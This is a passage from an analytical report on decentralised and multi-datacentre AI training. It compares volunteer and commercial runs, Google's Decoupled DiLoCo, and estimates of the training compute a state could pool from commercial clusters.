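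Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of at least 200 Mbps, and the median speed was 703 Mbps. More than half the nodes used gaming cards, and the rest used professional cards. In total, 330 contributor nodes took part, with a limit of about 60 at a time. They came and went constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When many left together around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the copies of the model took part in the averaging.

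Pluralis supplied a large part of the computing power itself. It ran every node in the first and last stages, which together had 30% of the network's peak speed, and four nodes in each of the other five stages. In total, the company ran 44 nodes and contributors ran about 60. Pluralis had access to all parts of the model in this run because it had nodes in every stage and stored the checkpoints, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses the full model in this system.

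The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the peak speed of its chips, that was 63% of what a central H100 cluster achieves with a similar model. Part of the gap came from the middle stages, where contributors' cards were busy less than about half the time. Pluralis kept more machines there than it needed so that the whole run wouldn't slow down when some left.

To measure quality, Pluralis trained a reference model on a central cluster for 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 in the public run. The reference had a slightly lower loss. It used the same compression and partial averaging as the public run, so the comparison shows only the effect of unreliable machines, not any damage from compression. Pluralis stopped the public run early. The learning rate was due to fall over 154,900 steps and was still above 60% of its peak when training ended, so a full run would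 probably have produced a better model.

### The claim of 107 billion parameters

The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) claims to hold the record for the largest decentralised model. In a press release about Covenant-72B, it said it had already trained DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method and did not produce a usable model. It trained a model with 107 billion parameters for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and does not report the total number of tokens or any benchmark scores. The test used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 machines, with software that limited traffic between them to 1 Gbps, so it simulated a slow network and did not involve independent contributors on the public internet.

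After 4,000 steps the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data parallelism. The 8% difference, which Qi and colleagues call negligible, is twice the largest gap that Charles and colleagues found between DiLoCo and data parallelism. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a perplexity of 67, which is far too high for a useful model. OpenDiLoCo's models with only 150 million parameters reached about 14, though on different text.

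The speed gain is more impressive. Over the 1 Gbps network, DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second and data parallelism processed 10.4, hence the company's claim of a 357-fold improvement. But at DiLoCoX's speed, training on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.1 trillion tokens, would take 18 years. 0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the result.

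### Reinforcement learning over the internet

To make its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used scattered machines for a later phase of training, reinforcement learning. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems for the run, which was the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of the end of 2025.

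The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training nodes adjust the parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, the nodes have no basis for adjusting the parameters. INTELLECT-2's software discarded those attempts, so the contributors had to generate more for each update.

Most of the work could therefore take place on the scattered machines, which used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model. The contributors sent back only text, but they needed fresh copies of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes and takes about 9 minutes to download at 1 Gbps, or 85 minutes at 100 Mbps. To avoid waiting, contributors can keep generating attempts with an older copy, which in this type of training is often two to five updates behind.

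INTELLECT-2 started from a model that someone else had pretrained, so it doesn't show that scattered machines could train a comparable model from scratch. Prime Intellect used the same general approach on a larger scale for its successor, INTELLECT-3, but trained it centrally. Epoch AI regards INTELLECT-3 as preparation for larger decentralised runs. Prime Intellect's choice of a central cluster is at least as notable, because the company was founded on decentralised training.

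### The pretraining runs compared

The FLOP figures in the table come from the $6ND$ formula, except the Pluralis-8B figure, which the company measured. The MMLU scores in the first row come from a version of the test that includes worked examples, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Link speed | Quality against a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
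| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 30 providers, up to 14 nodes at once | 0.5–4 Gbps | MMLU 37.5%; LLaMA-7B 35.1%, LLaMA-13B 46.9% |
| Consilience 40B (checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | Approved contributors, number unknown | Unknown | MMLU 24.2%; INTELLECT-1 32.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | At least 70, with 16.9 at once on average | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up (reported limits) | MMLU 67.1%; LLaMA-2-70B 65.6% |
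| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 330 nodes, about 60 at once, plus 44 company nodes | At least 200 Mbps, median 703 Mbps | Loss slightly above a central reference with the same compression |
| DiLoCoX-107B (method test) | 107 billion | Not reported | Not reported | 160 chips in 20 machines | 1 Gbps, simulated | Loss 4.20; data parallelism 3.90 |

All the runs were small compared with commercial training. Pluralis's whole network peaked at the speed of about 40 H100s. Covenant-72B's participants together averaged the equivalent of about 300 H100s, assuming each brought the minimum hardware. No public run has joined sites with thousands of chips each, as a state would if it pooled commercial clusters.

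### Is decentralised training catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training had recently grown about 5 times a year. The largest decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of $20/5 = 4$ each year, and closing it would take

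$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln 4} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training would take five and a half years to catch up. If it grew tenfold a year instead of twentyfold, catching up would take ten years, and at fivefold a year it would never happen.

The runs since then suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B appeared about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is equivalent to growth of about 5 times a year and only keeps pace with the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single much larger project could restore the earlier rate. Pluralis-8B, which appeared three months after Covenant-72B, used less compute than INTELLECT-1.

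Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, the same gap Epoch AI had estimated for decentralised runs in December 2025. If the compute used in frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the gap was about 3,000 times when Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026.

Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant AI's network was performing $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre could achieve in training. That estimate looks too high, because training Covenant-72B would have taken only six days at that speed. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about $7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, about 4,000 times less than the data centre.

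### Could volunteers supply enough chips?

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough chips for a frontier run this decade, even if the techniques work. Plenty of chips exist, but it is difficult to get their owners to commit them to one project. In December 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, and the largest data centres had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Many chips may also be idle for long periods.

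Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how far such networks might grow. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days this gives

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

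That is similar to the compute used for GPT-4 and about 40 times that used for Covenant-72B, but only a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The comparison is also generous, because Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas machines training one model have to keep exchanging updates, which loses some efficiency.

The second project is Bitcoin, whose participants earn money by running specialised computers. Epoch AI values their equipment at about 30 billion dollars. The same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. Bitcoin's chips are useless for training because they can perform only one kind of calculation, but the project shows how much scattered owners will invest when a network pays them reliably. A training network would need a comparable source of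 income, which a model could provide only after it starts earning money.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the largest decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. Combined with longer runs, this growth would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute as in 2025, and the rapid growth could last another three to six years. Jaghouar and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that with the right incentives, pooled computers could exceed any central training facility. They point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years.

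Participation so far gives some support to both views. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join Pluralis's run, and only 208 got in, mostly because the run was full. But 612 is a small number for a frontier project, and Pluralis also had a technical reason to limit the run's size, since adding more copies of a stage makes them more likely to drift apart. Covenant AI had fewer contributors than it had planned for, even though it paid them.

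Covenant AI required servers with eight B200s, each server equivalent to roughly 18 H100s, and attracted about 24 at a time. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 5,000 of these servers, before allowing for any loss from dividing the work.

Large AI companies have little reason to fill the gap, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. The Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, interviewed 36 people who build or research them. It too concluded, in October 2026, that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing remained concentrated, while working alternatives existed in all other areas. Epoch AI mainly doubts that thousands of owners could be persuaded to take part, but a government with the power to requisition their clusters would not have to persuade them.

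## What has been trained across distant commercial data centres?

Owners of commercial data centres have thousands of chips at each site and can rent or lay fast fibre between sites, an option that volunteers in the public runs lacked. They can pay for links fast enough to keep ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange at every step, or use low-communication methods over slower links. Companies have trained some of their largest models the first way, but the evidence for low-communication methods comes from much smaller models.

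### Full synchronisation over faster links

For a model with 671 billion parameters, an exchange would take 8 days over a home line but takes about 4 seconds at 10 terabits per second (Tbps). The 235,000 exchanges in the earlier example would take 12 days in total. A site can overlap part of that time with computation by sending the gradients of the last layers while it is still computing those of the first. The exchanges make training take longer but do not reduce the model's quality.

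In a test, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 chips in one data centre and then on two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 chips each. The two sites together ran at over 96% of the single site's speed, because traffic between the sites overlapped with traffic inside them. NVIDIA sells the hardware and measured the result itself, but the figure is plausible because, with data parallelism, training waits for the signal between sites only once per step.

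Smaller cloud companies can buy such links too. The network supplier DriveNets says it joined two data centres of the cloud company WhiteFiber, 83 kilometres apart, at 136 Tbps in each direction with a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes 0.83 milliseconds to make the round trip, so the equipment can't add much. DriveNets claims the same performance as at a single site, even for training methods that communicate heavily. That may be possible at this distance, because the 480 exchanges per step that tensor parallelism needs in a 120-layer model would add about 0.2 seconds of waiting, compared with 2.4 seconds at 1,000 kilometres.

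### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed

Google has described its method in the most detail. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *multicluster training*, Google put one replica of the model on each "superpod", a large block of its own AI chips (TPUs) with fast internal links, and used data parallelism between superpods. Epoch AI says that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in the same way across several data centre buildings. From the likely size of the run, it infers that Google used between 2 and 20 blocks of 8,960 chips, in two to four buildings that may all have been on one campus rather than far apart.

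Google also has sites further apart that it could use together. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, described three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It reported that Google was upgrading the region's fibre, and forecast that the four sites would form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. Google has not confirmed this forecast.

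Microsoft executives have discussed training over longer distances. Lockwood quotes Mark Russinovich as saying that training across data centres, "or even across regions", might in some cases be the only feasible way. Scott Guthrie said that Microsoft's network for AI could combine data centres around the world and carry up to 400 Tbps. A fortieth of that capacity would be enough for the 4-second exchange above. Neither executive named a model that Microsoft had trained this way in these remarks.

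Kryś and colleagues noted that OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, but the distances between them and the speed of the links are not public. So it is fairly clear that leading developers train single models in more than one building, but much less clear how often they do so over hundreds of kilometres.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a much larger training run to find out whether long distances would prevent it. Its plan would place data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, for a total of 10 gigawatts. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips in total and could perform $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

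The design keeps data parallelism, so the question is whether every exchange can finish in time. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for that much text, which gives 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lose no more than 5% of the time, the sites have to complete each exchange within about 250 milliseconds. At 16 bits per number the gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits, so on links of 6 petabits per second (6,000 Tbps) the exchange takes

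$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits per second}} + 0.024 \text{ seconds} \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}$$

where the 0.024 seconds is the time light takes to travel round the ring.

The links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, yet they would cost little compared with everything else:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
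| Fibre, including laying it | 4,800 km with 120 pairs of strands | $290 million |
| Network switches | About 240 at each site | $120 million |
| Data centre construction | 10 gigawatts | $90 billion |
| Servers | 51,000 racks | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Most of that is the cost of digging, which hardly depends on how much fibre goes into the trench.

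This is a calculation with some uncertain inputs. Epoch AI doubts that these power plants could lend so much capacity, though it thinks companies could find as much nearby. The batch size matters even more. If the critical batch were a quarter as large, updates would come every 1.2 seconds, and the same 5% limit would require links of over 30 petabits per second. Each site in a ring needs two links, but the network ports on the smallest site's servers total 44 petabits per second. The developer would have to accept a longer run or overlap more of the traffic with computation.

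### Why single sites come first

Even if the fibre is cheap, Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites before spreading their largest training runs over many states. It reasons that single sites are simpler to run and suit any training method. A fibre ring would also need construction permits in every state it crossed. One site planned with growth in mind is the data centre developer Crusoe's 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming, which is designed to allow expansion to 10 gigawatts.

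A shortage of power at single sites would give developers a reason to train across distant ones. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site that would generate more than a gigawatt for itself. According to a study that Epoch AI cites, the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year, but that capacity is scattered. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for runs above 10 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has since passed a gigawatt, so developers have not yet reached the limit of what a single site can draw.

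### How Decoupled DiLoCo avoids waiting

Sites without dedicated fibre need low-communication training. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo, its April 2026 version of DiLoCo, for large commercial runs. Its replicas don't wait for one another. In earlier versions they did, so a breakdown at one site could stop them all.

In a large run, something is nearly always broken. If each chip fails once a year on average and the run has $N$ chips, then

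$$\text{average time between failures} = \frac{1 \text{ year}}{N}$$

This is 3.5 minutes for 150,000 chips and 26 seconds for 1.2 million.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls each replica, together with its chips, a learner. The learners don't deal with each other during normal training. They send their changes to a central program, the syncer, which keeps the shared model. It runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips. Training then works as follows:

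1. Each learner trains on its own data without stopping. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each part of the model.
2. The syncer deals with one of 24 similar-sized parts of the model at a time, so each part has its turn every 24 steps ($H = 24$).
3. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments the minimum was one.
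4. It allows a short extra period for other learners to report, then merges the changes from all those that did and takes an outer step with Nesterov momentum.
5. It sends the new part to every connected learner. Each learner replaces its own copy and carries on.

The extra period, or grace window, uses time that would otherwise go to waste. Learners expect the new part two steps after the exchange begins, so the time to spare is

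$$\text{slack} = 2 \times \text{step time} - (\text{time to reach the minimum} + \text{time to exchange and merge})$$

Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, the first learner reports after 1 second, and the exchange takes 4 seconds. The slack is $10 - 5 = 5$ seconds, and the syncer can wait for slower learners for most of that time without delaying any learner.

The learners that take part may have done different amounts of work, so the syncer gives each a weight:

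$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

A learner that has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 24 (in units of a million tokens squared per step). A learner that has processed 12 million tokens gets a weight of 12 if it took 12 steps, but only 6 if it took 24. The rule gives more weight to changes from larger batches, which are less noisy.

Merging many learners also shrinks the update. Their outer gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, so the average of 16 equally long ones would be only a quarter as long as each. Google's researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately and multiply the results. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, doing this for everything except the table of token representations raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

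### Failures at one site

When a chip fails, its learner has to rearrange its work, but the other learners carry on. After a short interruption, the learner continues with slightly outdated parameters, which the syncer replaces part by part. After a long interruption, it copies the model and AdamW's running averages from a healthy learner and stores new updates until the copy is complete. The healthy learner keeps training during the transfer. In INTELLECT-1, by contrast, the whole run paused whenever a node joined.

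Google simulated runs in which each chip failed once a year. The table shows the share of computing time that went into useful steps. "Elastic" data parallelism can drop failed chips and continue with the rest:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |
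| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% |

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88% with 27%, a threefold gain. The gain over elastic data parallelism, which Google already uses, is about 1.5-fold. The researchers chose the failure rate arbitrarily, and their real experiments used about a thousand chips.

The experiments also tested whether failures during training harmed the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained with data parallelism and without failures. In tests on a smaller model, quality fell slightly with 16 learners.

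Rejoining would be the hardest part for sites with slow links. The method limits how outdated a returning learner can be, so the copy has to arrive within 24 steps or the rest of the run starts to wait. For a trillion-parameter model, the parameters and AdamW's two averages total 48 terabits at 16 bits per number. With 10-second steps, they would have to arrive within 240 seconds, which takes 200 gigabits per second (Gbps). Ordinary training with 4-bit messages would need only about 17 Gbps in each direction. An organiser might loosen the limit, but Google reports no test of a learner that returns with a much older copy.

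### Unequal chips and part-time sites

In the original DiLoCo, fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Google tested its new version on eight learners, four with one generation of TPU and four with another. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of random variation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under three rules for merging:

| When the syncer merges | Useful time | Text tests | Image tests |
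|---|---|---|---|
| After all 8 learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reports, plus the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Going ahead with a single learner kept every chip busy but badly damaged the model. The grace window restored the quality without adding any time. But an 18% difference in speed is modest. Nvidia's B200 chip is more than twice as fast as the H100, so a pool with both would have to give slower learners more chips, or rely on the weights to compensate for a much larger gap than Google tried.

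Mixing chips from different makers is harder within a site than between sites. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) describes software that lets the two makers' chips exchange data directly. A mixed cluster using this software reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia one on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With DiLoCo, an organiser can avoid most of the work of connecting different chips by giving each site one type, because only parameter changes have to pass between sites.

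Many commercial clusters would be free only some of the time. Google simulated this with four permanent learners and one to twelve extra learners that joined and left on a daily cycle. Total compute was fixed, so the extra learners could only shorten the run, at best to half its length. With twelve extra learners, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time and data parallelism in 80%. With four, Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% of the original time, while data parallelism took 102% because it lost more time reorganising and communicating than it gained from the extra chips. Test scores hardly changed.

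### Twelve billion parameters in four regions

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard says the run used 2 to 5 Gbps of long-distance bandwidth, which data centres can get from existing internet connections. Training was about as fast as with the same method and all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange between learners fitted within a single training step.

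According to the announcement, training was "more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods", meaning data parallelism over the same slow links. Decoupled DiLoCo sends only one twenty-fourth of the model at each step, so a gap of about this size is expected when the links are the bottleneck. Google's researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would arrange faster links first. Nvidia's two-site test shows how little speed is left to gain with faster links. The useful result is that sites with only a few gigabits per second between them could train as fast as neighbouring sites.

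The announcement's bandwidth chart gives simulated figures of 198 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo across eight data centres. The simulated model has 5 billion parameters and takes one second per step. The chips compute 95% of the time, and Decoupled DiLoCo uses 4-bit messages.

For the 12-billion-parameter run, Google reports speed but no token count or test scores. Its evidence on quality comes from the other experiments, most of which didn't use long-distance links. Those results should largely carry over to distant data centres, because the mathematics of merging doesn't depend on where the learners are. Long-distance delays could still affect quality if they changed which learners took part in each merge.

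### How far this is from the frontier

Commercial developers have probably already trained frontier-scale models across data centres with full synchronisation. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 took between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and the upper end equals its estimate for Grok 4. But a single company trained Gemini 2.5 on matching chips over its own network, probably across short distances. Nvidia's test used 3,072 chips across 1,000 kilometres, about a thirtieth of the number needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days.

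The low-communication runs are far smaller than Grok 4's training run. If Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, the run took about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/29,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Covenant-72B, trained by outside contributors over the internet, used about 28 times as much compute as Google's run would have.

These runs are strong evidence that distance, uneven chips or occasional failures would not by themselves prevent commercial clusters from training together. It is less clear how good the models would be with many large sites, or how the software would behave with a hundred times as many chips. No developer has publicly reported a low-communication run with thousands of chips at each of several distant sites.

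## How large a run could a state assemble from commercial clusters?

In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from small and medium-sized clusters. A rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic, but some of its inputs are little more than guesses.

### Ten sites of 30,000 chips

Suppose $M$ sites each hold $n$ H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of $p$ FLOP per second, and run at utilisation $u$ for $T$ seconds. Together they can match a single-site run of

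$$C = \frac{M \times n \times p \times u \times T}{k}$$

where $k$ is the extra-compute factor, the penalty for splitting a run between sites. For ten sites it is about 1.6.

Take ten sites with 30,000 H100-equivalents each. These would be fairly small commercial sites by the standards of 2026. The cloud company Nscale's site at Sines in Portugal, for example, had about 32,000 in April, according to Epoch AI. At 35% utilisation for 100 days, they would perform

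$$300{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 9 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Dividing by 1.6 leaves about $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, slightly more than the estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The pool could match Grok 4's training compute in about 88 days.

The peak speed of $10^{15}$ is the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is half its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that most frontier runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. A pool of commercial clusters would probably include older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that can do 8-bit arithmetic only on integers. The count of H100-equivalents takes that speed into account, although it is of little use in training, so 16 bits is the safer assumption. If every site could train at 8 bits with the same utilisation, the result would double.

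The 35% utilisation is close to the 36% that INTELLECT-1 reached with nodes on three continents. Covenant-72B reached only about a quarter of its chips' 16-bit peak. Both runs had a few hundred chips at most, so neither is a good guide to utilisation at sites with thousands.

Grok 4 is also an outdated comparison. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after its release, they would have reached about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026, about eight times what the ten-site pool could do.

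### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were. The results are after the extra-compute factor:

| Change | Equivalent single-site run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.1× |
| 5 sites | $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.7× |
| 20 sites | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.0× |
| 100 sites | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ | 7× |
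| Half of each site's chips | $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.6× |
| One fifth of each site's chips | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.2× |
| 50 days | $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.6× |
| 180 days | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.0× |
| 25% utilisation | $4.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.8× |
| 8-bit arithmetic at every site | $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.2× |
| Links of 10 gigabits per second | $5.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.0× |
| Links of 1 gigabit per second | $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.1× |

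The size of the run depends most on how many chips the state can use, because that number could plausibly vary by a factor of ten or more. It depends on how many sites there are and what share of each site's chips the state takes from customers.

The figure for 100 sites relies on an extrapolated extra-compute factor of 2.5. Tests on small models suggested a factor of about 7 at 64 sites. If 100 sites also had a factor of 7, they would match a single-site run of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, still more than twice the ten-site result.

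The share of chips diverted is the weakest input. The calculation assumes that the state takes all the chips at ten sites of 30,000, but taking a quarter of the chips at ten sites of 120,000 would give the same result. Epoch AI says that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. But idle time is spread over the day and across many machines, so it doesn't provide a block of chips that is free for 100 days. A state would have to take most of the chips it used from paying customers, and how much disruption it would accept cannot be predicted from any dataset.

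The length of a run is easier to judge. A six-month run, about the longest developers usually do, would allow about 1.8 times as much compute as a 100-day run. A state with no competitors might be willing to wait longer.

### How fast the links must be

Faster links help only until the chips no longer have to wait. To find that point, let $R$ be the pool's actual speed in FLOP per second and $B$ the number of tokens in a batch. A model with $N$ parameters needs $6NB$ FLOP per step, so a step takes $6NB/R$ seconds. If sites exchange $b$ bits per parameter every $H$ steps, the average traffic in each direction is

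$$\frac{Nb}{H \times 6NB/R} = \frac{bR}{6BH}$$

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model has more numbers to exchange, but each step takes longer in the same proportion. With 4-bit numbers, $H = 100$ and DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, the ten-site pool needs

$$\frac{4 \times 1.05 \times 10^{20}}{6 \times 63 \times 10^{6} \times 100} \approx 11 \text{ gigabits per second}$$

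If the sites spread each exchange over the whole interval before the next one and keep training meanwhile, as in Streaming DiLoCo, a 10-gigabit line would slow the run by about a tenth. On a 1-gigabit line, the run would take eleven times as long unless the sites exchanged less often and accepted a worse model.

Mixture-of-experts models need much faster links than dense models, because the sites exchange all the parameters while each token uses only some of them. The hypothetical model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan uses one in 18 of its parameters at a time, so training a model like it would take 18 times the bandwidth, or about 200 gigabits per second at each site. Larger batches or sparser messages would reduce this, but a pool with enough bandwidth for a dense model could still have far too little for the mixture-of-experts models that frontier developers now favour. No public survey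 covers the links that commercial AI sites already have, so the bandwidth assumed here is another guess.

### What pooling adds

A single site with 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform the same $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with no extra-compute factor and no long-distance links, so its run would be worth 60% more than the pool's. In June 2025, the largest site in the world was about that size. A year later, Epoch AI's data included seven sites with at least 300,000 H100-equivalents, all in the United States.

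Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Matching all of it would take about 126 sites of 30,000 H100-equivalents each, or 3.8 million in total, because more than half of their work would go to compensating for splitting the run across sites. A government with free use of a site like Colossus 2 would have little reason to split a run this way.

Pooling therefore matters mainly when the largest sites are unavailable. A treaty might have closed them, inspectors might be watching what runs on them, or an attack or power failure might have disabled them. Many countries have never built a site that large.

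China is somewhere in between. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 data was Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 123,000 at a site in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use, and its *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 at another site in the same region. Under the assumptions above, Zhangbei alone could perform $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days, about four fifths of the estimate for Grok 4. The three sites together would match a single-site run of $8.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, after dividing their combined compute by the factor of 1.24 for three sites.

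Linking these sites would roughly double the largest run possible at any one of them. The advantage may not last, because Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab site to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, more than all three sites combined had in 2026. If sites keep growing at that rate, a single site will again be large enough for the larger runs.

### Who owns the chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were operating. The ten-site pool would need less than 2% of those. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so these three developers were not using most of the world's AI chips.

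Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American government could therefore reach most of it through five companies, though some of their sites are abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so a pool drawn from several owners would probably include both types.

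For China, the most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
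| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented from sites abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so the ten-site pool would take a sixth of them. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop here is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million above.

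Chips rented abroad, by contrast, are on another state's territory, and their owner can cut off access. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. That reason is weak, because distance hardly slowed Nvidia's two-site test, and low-communication methods tolerate even longer delays.

### Where the data are thin

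Researchers know far more about who bought the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not give locations or include smuggled chips, and it groups a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other". It counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the developers who rent chips, but so far only the five largest American ones.

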